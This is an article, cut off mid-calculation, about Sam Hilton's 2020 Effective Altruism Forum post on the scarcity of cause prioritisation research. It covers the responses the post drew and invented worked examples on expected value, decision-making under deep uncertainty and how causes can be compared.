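# Sam Hilton's "The case of the missing cause prioritisation research": its claims, the replies and what followed

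## Effective altruism and the search for the best causes, up to August 2020

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. Most act by giving money or choosing a career. A smaller number research where money and effort would do the most good. On 16 August 2020, Sam Hilton (2020) posted *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the name weeatquince. He wrote that he had looked for this research and found very little. The EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page lists the post with 309 points and 88 comments.

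The argument depends on a distinction between causes and interventions. A cause is a broad problem, and an intervention is a specific way of working on it. Global health is a cause, and handing out bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria-carrying mosquitoes, is an intervention. In *Cause prioritization research*, a 2014 survey of the field, Grace borrows a more exact definition from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which defines a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people working on them tend to interact and where judging their work takes knowledge of overlapping subjects. Someone who can judge a bednet charity has much of the knowledge needed to judge a charity that hands out malaria drugs, but little of the knowledge needed to judge a campaign for farm animals.

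Hilton used "cause prioritisation research" broadly, to mean research into which causes and kinds of action do the most good. The term has no sharp boundary because, as *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* points out, it is hard to see how anyone could rank two causes without at least implicitly considering the interventions available in each. Grace's survey therefore also counts comparisons of single interventions from different causes, such as reforestation and advocacy for a particular immigration law.

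### Hilton before the post

Hilton came across effective altruism in 2011 through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He gave money for bednets, which he saw as only the best option that a tiny amount of research had found so far, and he expected researchers to move on to economic growth, political change and the long-run effects of aid. From 2013 to 2017 he ran the movement's London community, where newcomers asked him questions that the existing research did not answer. He used to reply that the movement was young and had no answer yet, but he wrote that after a few years "the excuse got thin".

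Hilton had also spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, during which he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy and worked on financial stability at the Treasury, according to a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, *Sam Hilton*). Writing under his forum name, weeatquince (2025), he recalled in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* that he and a colleague took over running the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in late 2018. All-party groups bring together members of both Houses of the UK Parliament who share an interest. They have formal status but no powers or public budget.

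The group's operation was small. Hilton worked on it four days a week from March 2019, and fifteen months of the group's work cost about £38,000. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians to 75, and the House of Lords agreed to the group's request for a special committee on how the country prepares for risks. These figures come from *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (weeatquince, 2020), Hilton's own account to funders, which he posted on the forum on 12 August 2020. In its introduction he made the complaint about policy that he expanded on four days later. He wrote that even if top programmers should work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want of them), it does not follow that good policy people do more good in AI policy than in macroeconomics, institution design or nuclear non-proliferation.

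Hilton wrote as an insider with a practical question and some stake in the answer. He was reviewing his own career and considering a new organisation to research policy interventions. A gap in the field would have been a reason to start one. He said so openly and asked readers to talk him out of it if they could.

### The organisations he would judge

GiveWell, the best known of these organisations, evaluates charities and recommends the most cost-effective, mostly in global health. One of its early projects, GiveWell Labs, searched for promising causes on behalf of large donors and grew into Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made about 1,000 grants worth more than $1.1 billion since 2012, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda version 2.1*. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who promise part of their proceeds to charity, and researches where that money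 should go. Its publications include a profile of Hilton's group, *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. 80,000 Hours advises people on which jobs would let them do the most good.

Two of the organisations were institutes at Oxford University. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) worked on the subject's foundations in philosophy and economics. Its *GPI research agenda* (2019) put longtermism first, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Future of Humanity Institute studied humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to its survival, with a heavy emphasis on AI. Outside the universities, Rethink Priorities did research for the movement, much of it on animal welfare, and Charity Entrepreneurship looked for neglected interventions and helped people found charities to deliver them.

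So many organisations worked in or near the field that an outsider could easily assume someone was already doing the research. Hilton says he had assumed this himself.

### Christiano's argument

To support the claim that more research would be worthwhile, Hilton cited Paul Christiano's essay *The Case for Cause Prioritization as the Best Cause*. Christiano had drafted it in 2013–14, while he was a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. In Hilton's summary, Christiano argues that some causes do far more good than others, possibly by orders of magnitude, and that people in the movement should not yet be confident in their favourites, because many of their current approaches rest on speculative assumptions about long-term effects. If so, their present choices are probably well short of the best available, and even modest progress in choosing would do a lot of good.

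Christiano also argued that research would bring progress, a claim that Michael Wiebe later attacked in a comment under Hilton's post. Christiano reasoned that hardly anyone had tried, that the work done so far had proved difficult but not impossible, that useful research programmes were easy to name, and that people had made headway on hard subjects before. Even if the research failed, researchers would learn what makes the subject hard.

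Christiano explained the reasoning in more detail in two interviews in March 2014. In *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, he told Stafforini that he would not be surprised if his best-guess charity in ten years did several times as much good as his current one. A donor who believes this has a reason to wait instead of giving now. If money can help donors learn faster, funding that learning is better still. Christiano accepted that, on this view, scaling up a successful health programme did not much interest him unless donors would learn something from it.

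One reply is that good done early compounds, but Christiano thought it does so slowly. A cash gift to a poor family earns a very high return at first, but as the benefit spreads to more people, its growth slows to that of the world economy, which is below the market return. He was more worried that well-informed donors would multiply and take the best opportunities first. But their growth is limited, because a share of all giving that starts at 0.1% can grow by 20% a year for only about 40 years before it reaches 100%.

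*Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014) is an email exchange between Christiano and Katja Grace, then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano said that the best philanthropy of the distant future might be ten or a hundred times as effective as the best at the time. He also argued that research should begin with causes rather than charities. Judging a charity well requires a deep understanding of its field, which takes a lot of work to build, so donors have to choose a field before they can judge the charities in it. Knowledge of a field also stays useful for longer, because charities come and go.

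Christiano said that his views rested largely on a priori reasoning and that he was hesitant to speak with authority. Pablo Stafforini, the interviewer, supported them by observing that every effective altruist he could think of with a long enough record of donations had once backed causes that they now considered significantly worse than their current ones. This shows that such people change their minds, but their choices improved only if their later judgment was better. Stafforini also raised the argument of Brian Tomasik, another writer in the movement, that charities differ in effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by much less within one field. That argument challenges the more extravagant figures, although a tenfold difference would be enough for Christiano's purposes.

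The scarcity of the research is better documented. In *Cause overview*, the short version of her survey, Grace (2014) put the combined budget of the groups working directly and publicly on cause prioritisation at around $3 million a year, against several billion dollars a year of funding that such work might substantially influence. She warned that most of her interviewees belonged to the same young movement, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. She also warned that the research might be scarce because donors had overlooked it, or because they had considered it and judged it not worth the money. Christiano leaned towards the first explanation, at least for research on long-term effects. He argued that if many people had tried and failed, there would be public discussion of the failures, and he saw very little.

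### What the research would have to achieve

For example, suppose a research project costs £1m and has a 5% chance of finding a use for £100m that does twice as much good per pound as its present use. If the project succeeds, the £100m will do as much good as £200m would have done in its present use, a gain worth £100m. With a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is £5m, five times the project's cost.

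The £5m is real only if the people who hold the £100m act on the finding. They have to hear of it, believe it and be free to move the money. Let *a* stand for the share of the £100m that they would in fact move. Then

expected gain = 0.05 × *a* × £100m = *a* × £5m.

The project breaks even when *a*, the share of the money that funders would move, is 20%. If they would move only 10%, £1m of research produces an expected gain of £500,000, and it would have been better to give the £1m away directly. The other inputs matter as much. With a 1% chance of success, the project breaks even only if funders move all the money. With a 5% chance of finding a use ten times as good, and full uptake, the expected gain is £45m, so the result depends heavily on how much better some causes are than others.

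Grace did a similar calculation with actual totals. Americans gave over $300 billion to charity a year. If $5 million of research improved the impact of 0.1% of that by 5%, and the improvement lasted ten years, it would be worth $150 million of extra giving. She thought these figures plausible, and in the same survey she described the value of the research as "highly contingent on it being used by funders". Its value therefore depends largely on how much money was open to persuasion. In 2014 Christiano was confident of at least a few million dollars a year from donors with no prior commitment to a cause. With £5m a year in place of the £100m in the example, the research would need four years to earn back its cost, even if every donor followed the advice.

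Christiano told Grace that the case for the research rested mainly on building up expertise and methods over a long time, not on quickly finding something twice as effective, so he would not have relied on an example like this one. On that view, a first project that finds nothing may still have been worth funding, because later researchers can use what was learned from it. But this makes the argument hard to test, since one would expect a few years with little progress whether Christiano was right or the problem was too hard.

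### Todd's reasons in August 2020

By 2020 there was much more money for such research to influence. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Why I've come to think global priorities research is even more important* (2020) that the movement was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had thousands of people working directly on its causes, probably several times as many as five years before. "Global priorities research" is the name that he and GPI use for much the same field. His post reached the forum on 15 August, the day before Hilton's. He treated the research as a multiplier on everything else the movement did, so that its value rises as the movement grows. He qualified this in a footnote, saying that research done today mostly brings forward discoveries that somebody would have made later, so its value depends on the movement's size over its whole future rather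 than in any one year.

Todd had other reasons, each of which he called weak by itself. He had come to see how little anyone knew about what longtermism implies in practice. A few years earlier, the priority had seemed fairly clearly to be reducing threats to human survival over the coming decades, especially those from AI. Now there were alternatives, such as saving resources for a later, better-informed generation or working on the conditions that make catastrophes more likely, and almost nobody had studied the pros and cons of each. Much money and many people had also gone into AI safety, while prioritisation research had grown more slowly and so was now relatively more neglected.

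One of Todd's reasons was that he had become less inclined to expect advanced AI very soon, which made patient research look better. By the same reasoning, such research looks worse to anyone who does expect advanced AI soon, and Todd excluded the most urgent forms of longtermism from his claim that the research is robustly good.

He also listed drawbacks, which he considered minor. Academic economists were still hard to attract, few people could contribute, and some observers had noticed that no argument from the last couple of years had transformed the field. The post also asked readers to donate to GPI, and Todd disclosed that two of 80,000 Hours' trustees worked there.

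Six minutes after publishing his own post, Hilton commented under Todd's that he strongly agreed. Both thought the field needed more investment. Todd's first reason for optimism, however, was the good progress he saw at GPI, in papers on the case for longtermism and on whether to give now or later. Hilton thought GPI had produced useful philosophy but few answers that he could expect to use within the next few decades, and his post gave the movement's cause prioritisation research as a whole a mark of 28%.

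## What Hilton found missing, and the corrections he received

In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, Hilton marked the movement out of ten on five kinds of research: 5 for investigating and comparing a broad range of causes, 0 for work that starts from different ethical views, 2 for policy and other kinds of power besides money, 1 for evidence beyond randomised controlled trials, and 6 for longtermist work that goes beyond speculation. The total was 14 out of 50, or 28%. He presented it half-jokingly, placing it between two badly reviewed films, and did not say what the movement would have to do to earn one more mark.

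Adding up the marks treats the five gaps as equally important. Giving half the weight to longtermist work and splitting the rest evenly among the other gaps produces a total of 40%, while giving half to evidence beyond trials produces 21%. No weighting can produce more than 60%, because the highest mark he gave was 6. The fairness of the individual marks therefore matters more than the total.

Hilton based the marks on public documents, mainly the organisations' plans and research agendas. He later added a note saying he had not talked to all of the organisations and might have mischaracterised some. Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics, commented that much, perhaps most, of the newest research was in documents that outsiders could not read. If so, any of the marks could be too low, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Vinding also thought the secrecy was a problem, because it stops sceptical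 outsiders from criticising the research or finding out what drives an organisation's priorities. Private research would not have helped Hilton answer a newcomer's question in London either, though it may guide the funder that pays for it.

### Comparing causes and values

Hilton found the broad comparison of causes half done. Open Philanthropy had briefly investigated individual causes, Founders Pledge had done the same for a few, and Charity Entrepreneurship studied interventions in finer detail. But he found little that compared causes with each other, apart from two Open Philanthropy spreadsheets and occasional remarks in Founders Pledge's reports.

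A forum user called MichaelStJules pointed to relevant animal research. Rethink Priorities was studying sentience and how much welfare different animals are capable of, which a donor needs to know before weighing chickens against people. Charity Entrepreneurship had compared the welfare of several species, including humans, under different conditions. Founders Pledge had compared the Humane League, an animal charity, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, and had tested how much the result depended on the assumptions. These are comparisons across causes of the kind Hilton wanted, but they all concern the choice between people and animals and would not help a donor choose between economic growth and preventing wars.

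The zero was for the lack of any systematic work on which causes look best from different ethical views. Classical utilitarians judge actions by the total happiness they produce, and Hilton had struggled in London to find material for people who did not think roughly this way. He had started a giving group there for donors with strong intuitions about equality and justice. He also thought the gap was affecting who joined the movement. More and more newcomers already favoured global development, animal welfare or preventing extinction, and he feared that a movement of such people would never recognise a fourth cause.

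Two commenters supplied counterexamples. Tobias Baumann, who worked on the subject, said there was quite a bit of cause prioritisation research from a suffering-focused perspective, which gives special weight to preventing suffering. Some of it concerned s-risks, risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Hilton replied that he was very glad of it. MichaelStJules listed academic papers, including one by Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer on "effective justice", a possible movement that would promote justice as effectively as its resources allow.

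MichaelStJules also cited a result by Christian Tarsney of GPI about average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare instead of total welfare. Tarsney found that if the world contains a very large population whom our choices do not affect, the average view and several others rank our options much as the total view does. If that holds, some of the research Hilton found missing would have changed nothing in practice. MichaelStJules conceded, though, that most of the alternatives studied in this way were only slight variations on total utilitarianism. Hilton's figure of zero was too low, but a newcomer concerned mainly with justice would still have found no list of causes, only some philosophy papers.

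### Policy, and power besides money

Most existing research was about how to do good with money. Hilton found very little for someone whose main resource was political capital, public status or influence in the media. His main example was AI policy, which he said was a huge focus of the movement but had a weak justification. As in his report to funders, he argued that a good case for programmers working on AI alignment does not by itself justify policy people working on AI policy. The alternatives he named here also included resilience to disasters, climate change, democracy promotion and political polarisation.

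The inference he attacked assumes that the best cause for one resource is the best for every resource. An invented case, with figures in units of good, shows how that assumption can be wrong.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| £1m of donations | 100 | 40 |
| One year of political access | 10 | 60 |

A donor should choose A, and a former minister with a year to spare should choose B. If a movement has one of each, sending both to A because it is "the top cause" produces 110 units, and sending both to B produces 100. Sending the donor to A and the minister to B produces 160, so following a single ranking of causes loses the movement at least 50 units.

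Programmers and policy advisers do face different obstacles. A few people with the right skills may solve a technical problem regardless of what Parliament is debating, but an adviser needs a minister with a decision to make and a proposal worth showing them. A field can have urgent technical problems without having such a proposal ready.

But the case proves only that the inference is invalid. If a year of access produced 70 units in A instead of 10, A would be the better choice for both people. The figures may also depend on one another. If the technical work in A leads to safety methods that companies will adopt only when the law requires it, political access is worth more in A because the programmers are already there. A defender of AI policy could argue this way, and Hilton had no estimates to answer with. He complained that the movement had settled on AI policy without comparing it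 properly with the alternatives. He accepted that the comparison would be "a mighty undertaking" and expected no answers soon.

Hilton discussed only 80,000 Hours under this heading. He wrote that it seemed to have done some of this research but was now concentrating on its "priority paths", the careers it recommended most strongly. He did not expect it to do much more high-level prioritisation research soon. Two of its staff corrected him. One of them, Robert Wiblin, said that 80,000 Hours had always had limited staff time for such research, was doing no less than before, and aimed to spend about 10% of team time on it. He pointed to recent posts by his colleague Arden Koehler on careers and global problems beyond the current priorities.

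Benjamin Todd explained that Hilton had misread a plan to divide effort 50/30/20. The plan divided the work of delivering advice among audiences and did not concern the balance between research and delivery. About half the effort was going to people outside the priority paths. The share of effort going to research was similar to the past, but total research time had risen because the team had grown.

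Hilton apologised, said that he had been extrapolating from what he could find online, and edited the post. He still thought that the movement's organisations moved too quickly from exploring causes to exploiting the ones they had chosen, but admitted that this was hard to argue to anyone more certain than he was about which causes matter. The correction refutes his claim that 80,000 Hours was retreating from research, at least in 2020, some years before it turned its attention mainly to AI. It has little effect on the score of 2 out of 10, which remains in the post, because neither Wiblin nor Todd said that any of the 10% was spent on how to prioritise with political power.

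### Beyond trials and beyond speculation

Hilton's last two gaps came from a split he saw in the movement between "empiricals" and "theorists". The empiricals distrust common sense and want hard data, ideally from a few randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. The theorists choose causes by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hilton admitted that these descriptions were partly caricature. He placed himself between the two groups and wanted each to move towards the middle.

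Hilton thought the empiricals had shown that they could identify health programmes that work and compare them. He wanted them to move on to harder subjects, such as the long-run effects of those programmes, economic growth, policy change, mental health and access to painkillers. GiveWell had planned to widen its research in 2018 and 2019 but reported afterwards that it had "failed to achieve this goal", mainly for lack of staff. Its plan for new research in 2020 covered only public health. Open Philanthropy mostly deferred to GiveWell in this area, though it funded policy work at the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Hilton found no useful new research apart from a small amount by Founders Pledge, and he gave a score of 1 out of 10.

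MichaelStJules replied that animal welfare researchers were already going beyond RCTs because they had few to rely on. Humane League Labs, for instance, was using observational data to estimate the effects of campaigns aimed at companies. But Hilton's complaint was about international development, and he had exempted animal activists from the split in a footnote. MichaelStJules's other example fits the complaint better. Charity Entrepreneurship, which generally looked beyond RCTs, had helped to found the Happier Lives Institute, a new organisation that studied wellbeing and mental health. Hilton had mentioned the institute himself, though not under this heading.

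He found more to praise on the theorists' side. Open Philanthropy was trying to influence policy that affects the far future and was researching related questions, although he could not tell how it compared causes. GPI had produced only philosophy papers. Phil Trammell, who worked there, confirmed this and added that it had just hired two economists. Hilton believed that he could save a life for about £3,000. Before giving that up for the sake of the long-run future, he wanted evidence that anyone can reliably change its course, comparisons between ways of doing so, and "less dodgy reasoning", by which he mainly meant less use of expected value calculations when nobody knows the probabilities.

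### Expected value under deep uncertainty

Hilton set out this last complaint on 5 September in *How to think about an uncertain future* (weeatquince, 2020). He began with the economist Frank Knight, who in the 1920s distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Researchers now use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. From the late 1980s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works with the US military, developed methods for such situations. In one, planners write down a plan, identify the assumptions it depends on, and check how badly it would fail if each were false. In another, they run a model under many sets of assumptions to see what each produces, without asking which is most likely.

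Hilton's second example came from business. He said that after the 2008 financial crisis, risk managers in finance largely stopped ranking dangers by likelihood. They now ask how large each danger is and how vulnerable the firm would be if it happened.

His conclusion was narrower than the tone of either post suggested. He objected to using expected value calculations as the main tool where the probabilities are guesses. He thought they worked well for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them, and he did not deny that the best action might be the one with the highest true expected value. For policy careers, he argued that people who cannot predict the future should prepare to adapt to it, which might mean learning risk management or general policy design instead of specialising in AI policy.

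In another invented case, there are three possible futures. Plan X yields 100 in the first and nothing in the others, and plan Y yields 30 in each. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it yields there than the better plan.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Plan Y | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

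If *p* is the probability of the first future, X has an expected value of 100*p* and Y has an expected value of 30, so X is better only if *p* is above 0.3. If informed guesses at *p* range from 0.1 to 0.6, the calculation cannot show whether X or Y is better, however precise it looks, and to that extent the example supports Hilton.

But dropping the probabilities does not settle the choice between X and Y either. Someone who chooses the plan with the better worst outcome takes Y, while someone who chooses the plan with the smaller maximum regret takes X. Both are standard rules for choosing without probabilities. In one footnote Hilton defined a robust option as one that keeps the chance of failure low across many scenarios, and in the next he described building a model to minimise regret. These two aims can conflict in the same way. If failure means getting less than 20, Y never fails,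 so the first aim favours Y and the second favours X. If failure means getting less than 50, Y fails in every future and X in only two, so both aims favour X.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at GPI, raised a related worry in the comments. Methods meant to avoid probabilities may still rely on them implicitly, by treating every scenario as equally likely. In the example, equal weights give X an average of 33, which beats Y's 30. If the analyst splits the second future into two versions, X pays out in one future of four and its average falls to 25, below Y's, though nothing in the world has changed. Mogensen also asked why a planner who wants robustness should accept any plan that is good enough, as RAND's researchers advise, rather than look for the most robust one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) took up both problems in *Tough enough?* and looked for a justifiable version of RAND's rule.

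Other readers questioned Hilton's facts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that explicit expected value calculations are a poor way to reason, but doubted that longtermists relied on them much. He noted that Open Philanthropy's leadership had argued against doing so. Hilton admitted that his view came from "vague experience" and not from a full assessment. MichaelStJules then searched the literature and found examples of longtermist work that relied on such calculations and work that did not. Stephen Clare of Founders Pledge pointed out that forecasters trained by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had beaten US intelligence analysts, which counts against the view that prediction has little to offer.

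A year later another reader, Linch, asked what evidence there was that the US military handled uncertainty well. Hilton replied that he had no historical evidence that RAND's methods had worked for the military. He had only a theoretical case and good impressions of people in the field, which he called "pretty weak evidence", and he said his views had probably changed since he wrote the post. In 2021 he published a less confrontational version, *A practical guide to long-term planning*, which presented the disagreement as a failure of longtermist theorists and practical planners to understand each other.

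Hilton had more direct evidence about government. In a footnote to his August post, he had promised a report with CSER, the Cambridge centre. He wrote it with Caroline Baylon, and it came out on 12 November as *Risk management in the UK* (2020). They argued that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment neglected risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, and they recommended greater use of vulnerability assessments. In February 2021, Hilton restated the findings in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* for the parliamentary committee that he had helped to campaign for. He explained that he and Baylon had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, and that the assessment left out any risk less likely than a 1-in-100,000-year event. Officials therefore had to estimate a probability before they could decide whether to list a danger, even where any estimate was speculative.

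The report's main example, COVID-19, supports Hilton's complaint less well than it seems to. The government's 2017 risk register listed emerging infectious diseases but put the toll at up to 100 deaths. Officials could have corrected this underestimate with a better forecast, since academic papers available at the time warned that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. Hilton himself recommended in his evidence that the government publish quantified predictions so that risk assessors could learn from their errors. He wanted officials to put less weight on shaky probabilities but to keep making forecasts.

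It is also uncertain how well vulnerability assessment would work outside a firm. In an earlier submission to Parliament by researchers at CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, Hilton and two colleagues wrote that it was unclear how appropriate the method would be even at national level. A firm can look for its own weak points, but a donor choosing between bednets and nuclear non-proliferation has to decide whose weak points matter most, and needs some common measure to do so. Hilton had granted in the September post that expected value calculations are especially useful for comparing different domains, and cause prioritisation consists largely of such comparisons.

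## Neglected or too hard? The dispute over why the research was scarce

In the last part of *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, Hilton asked why a movement that cared so much about choosing causes did so little to compare them. He listed four barriers in what he saw as their order of importance and suggested a remedy for each. He ranked the difficulty of the work third, but several readers, some of whom had done such research, would have ranked it first.

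### Hilton's four barriers

Hilton thought the most important barrier was that an organisation that only does research has no clear theory of change, an account of how its work would improve the world. A large funder can act on its own findings by moving its own money. Academics can publish, and an organisation with a big audience, such as 80,000 Hours, can advise its readers. A new research group has to do the research and then either build an audience or persuade other organisations to use the results. His example was Let's Fund, which had done some useful research but struggled to show that it moved money. In the earlier example of a £1m project, this problem concerns *a*, the share of the money that funders would actually move.

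He suggested that a new group start with enough cause-neutral funding (money not tied to a particular cause) to show what it could do. A large funder or 80,000 Hours might also promise beforehand to use the findings. A group working on policy could recruit a former senior politician to its board so that people in government would notice its research.

The next barrier Hilton described was that many organisations seemed to be doing the work already. In his account, they decided what mattered most to their own satisfaction, though not necessarily anyone else's, and then specialised. The Future of Humanity Institute had concentrated on AI and GiveWell on global health. He granted that specialising had greatly improved GiveWell's recommendations. But people hesitate to start something they think already exists, and funders want to know how a newcomer differs. He wrote the post to address this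 barrier by convincing people that nobody was doing the work.

The research is hard because it draws on ethics, economics, history and international relations, and few people know enough about all of them. Hilton proposed employing few permanent staff and spending heavily on research commissioned from specialists. He also wanted people from several disciplines to help draft research agendas. An economics student had told him that the economics in GPI's agenda read as though philosophers had written it. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who worked at GPI, replied that this was accurate.

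The last barrier was that funders choose a cause and stick with it. A co-founder of Rethink Priorities had strongly supported practical prioritisation research, but the organisation had mostly studied animal welfare interventions. It said this was mainly because it had to follow the funding. Hilton thought funders who had benefited from past prioritisation research should set aside part of their future budgets for more of it.

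These remedies depend on one another more than Hilton acknowledged. A research group with no theory of change needs cause-neutral money to prove its worth, but Hilton complained that funders rarely give such money. The policy research organisation he proposed would have faced the same problem.

While drafting the post, Hilton began to wonder whether the research was impossible. He drew most hope from the fact that individuals posting on the forum had produced some of the best of it. He listed five posts, on economic growth, malevolent leaders, climate change, pain relief and drug policy. Forum users later voted on the most valuable posts of the movement's first decade, and *Results from the First Decade Review* (2022) lists two of the five among the prizewinners, with the one on growth in first place. Hilton's own post is not among them, though it had won $300 as runner-up for August in the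 Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize* (2020).

Those votes show that readers valued the two posts. They are weaker evidence that cause prioritisation is tractable, because each of the five concentrates on one subject, and arguing that a subject deserves more attention is easier than comparing it with several others. Hilton had also chosen successes, and nobody knows how many people started a similar project and gave up.

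### The argument from difficulty

Ben Snodin agreed that cause prioritisation had made little progress in about five years, but his impression was that the movement had invested significant resources in it and that the problem was just very hard. He included GPI, Rethink Priorities, parts of the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and forecasts of AI progress in that investment. His definition of cause prioritisation included studies of single causes and basic questions such as what has moral value. Hilton was mainly looking for comparisons between causes, so they disagreed partly about what to count. Snodin attributed the lack of comparisons to disagreement about which moral theory is correct and about facts that could overturn any ranking, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive.

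Michelle Hutchinson, who had set up GPI, gave the example of AI Impacts, which began essentially as a cause prioritisation project. Researchers comparing development programmes could build on a large published literature, but there was far less published work to help them compare AI with other causes, or one approach to AI safety with another. AI Impacts therefore decided to study first how fast and how abruptly AI was likely to develop. This is the best evidence in the discussion that the research was hard, because a team had set out to do roughly what Hilton wanted and found that it had to address another question first.

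Hutchinson added that the movement's growth had changed which research was worth doing. When Giving What We Can first published recommendations, it had about 30 members, and a quick comparison of education with deworming was useful to them. With far more money at stake, slow foundational work becomes worthwhile. This work produces far fewer usable results per hour, so an outsider may think less work is going on.

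Jan Kulveit described the same experience from his own research. He thought people had already found some of the easy results, and beyond them he kept running into questions that could change the answer and that nobody understood well enough. One was whether people's reports of happiness or pain follow a linear scale. Suppose one programme moves a single patient's pain from 9 to 8 on a ten-point scale, and another moves five patients from 6 to 5. If the points are equal units, the second programme does five times as much good as the first. If each point stands for a tenfold increase in pain, the first does 200 times as much good as the second. A researcher who meets such a question can assume an answer and continue with the ranking, or stop to study the question itself. Kulveit usually found the second option more interesting and more tractable, but the work it produces doesn't look like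 a ranking of causes.

The most direct criticism came from Michael Wiebe, then a PhD student. Hilton, following Christiano, had argued that people have made progress on hard subjects before. Wiebe called this survivorship bias because it leaves out the hard subjects that people gave up on after making no progress. He also rejected the argument that the movement should at least try, saying it should do so only if the expected return is better than that of the next best use of the money, and that returns might already have diminished. He thought it was obviously a waste to pay researchers to look for evidence that anyone can influence the next few centuries, since nobody has been collecting data for that long.

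Wiebe's point about survivorship is sound and weakens the general argument for optimism, but his point about data goes too far. Hilton had asked how similar efforts had gone in the past, and historians can study what became of constitutions, religious orders and endowments founded centuries ago. Such evidence would be poor by the standards of a trial, but people who now rely on speculation might still learn something from it.

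Hilton answered that he had never worked in pure research and had "somewhat parroted" Christiano. His intuition came from government, where he judged about two thirds of policy development to be very easy because officials can find an existing answer and apply it, as they could with US police reform or UK tax policy. He considered the remaining third very difficult because it involves new problems with no known solution, as with financial stability. He thought making decisions under uncertainty included plenty of easy work, since enterprise risk management and other fields had methods that the movement rarely discussed. He said he was explaining where his view came from and that it was not a strong case.

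Wiebe replied that applying known answers can be very hard in itself, and pointed to research on state capacity, the ability of governments to carry out their policies. Hilton's own examples support Wiebe. If officials already know how to reform the police, they lack a reason to act, and another research organisation would not supply one. The estimate does support the cheaper project of collecting methods from other fields and testing whether they help. Hilton attempted some of this in his September post on uncertainty.

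Richard Ngo began by denying that cause prioritisation was the most valuable thing the movement had produced. He thought its big ideas were ethical: a revival of demanding personal duties, longtermism, and some practical consequences of caring about welfare, such as the importance of wild animals' suffering, that philosophers had largely overlooked. He thought it had borrowed most of its ideas about how the world works from economists and other groups. On this view, its past successes in prioritisation came mainly from applying an ethical principle where nobody else had.

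Ngo argued that this kind of success is worth less to longtermists, who mostly try to raise the chance that humanity's future goes acceptably well. To do that, they need to understand the future and find ways to influence it that others are not already competing for. Few people look for new ways to be altruistic, but many want to understand and control the future for their own ends, so a small movement has less of an advantage in that work. Prioritisation therefore became harder as more of the movement's members became longtermists. Ngo thought this was enough to explain the missing research.

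But that explanation covers only the gap in longtermist research. Hilton's lowest marks included those for evidence beyond trials in international development and for research based on other ethical views. A shift towards longtermism could explain those gaps only by drawing people away, which is a form of neglect. Another reader pointed out that if impact is hard to measure, the movement has more reason to keep looking, because a cause with its own organisations and momentum is hard to abandon if it later turns out to do harm. Hilton and Ngo both cited the post on malevolent leaders, Hilton as evidence that the research was feasible and Ngo as an example of the hard kind of breakthrough that longtermists need.

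Hilton's main reply to the argument from difficulty was to list cases that he thought difficulty did not explain. He said that 80,000 Hours was doing less research because it was content with its conclusions, that GPI was new, that Rethink Priorities was following its funding, and that AI strategy was also difficult but was progressing much faster. The claim about 80,000 Hours was wrong, as Todd explained that it had not cut its research. GPI's newness explains why it had published little, but is not evidence about how hard the subject is. The comparison with AI strategy would be persuasive if Hilton had shown what progress that field had made. Rethink Priorities is his best case, because its co-founder wanted to do the research and its staff were already doing related work.

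He also defended his view that organisations stop exploring too soon. He wrote that continued exploration attracts a more varied membership and counters people's optimism about causes they have already chosen. These reasons hold even if the next search is unlikely to find a better cause, but they do not show how much a movement should spend on searching.

### Trammell's alternative to ranked lists

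Philip Trammell agreed that there was surprisingly little prioritisation research, but he suspected Hilton might be overlooking some of it. People usually imagine such research as listing causes, estimating the consequences of working on each, and ranking the results. Trammell expected that this approach was rare mainly because those who try it typically conclude that it is not the most helpful method.

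The consequences on the list interact. Suppose a government is choosing between raising this year's GDP and cutting this year's carbon emissions. If it cuts emissions, people consume less this year and suffer less climate damage next year. They also have less capital next year to limit the damage, and more reason to allow emissions again. More predictable weather makes production easier, which may raise or lower emissions. These effects also change what the government would gain by raising GDP, so the government can never finish the list.

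Economists use an integrated assessment model instead. They write equations for a very simplified world in which governments, individuals and the climate affect one another. The government chooses what to maximise, then solves for the carbon cap and green energy subsidy that maximise it. Trammell wanted altruists to do the same, with a model just detailed enough to include the options they are considering. His two examples were his own paper on patient philanthropy (saving money to give later) and Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper on existential risk and economic growth.

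A much smaller invented model shows how the answer can differ from a ranking. A donor has £10m to divide between safety and growth. Humanity's chance of survival is 50%, and each £1m spent on safety adds 4 percentage points. The future is worth 100 if humanity survives, and each £1m spent on growth adds 10. If the donor spends *x* million pounds on safety and the rest on growth, then

expected value = (0.5 + 0.04*x*) × (200 − 10*x*) = 100 + 3*x* − 0.4*x*².

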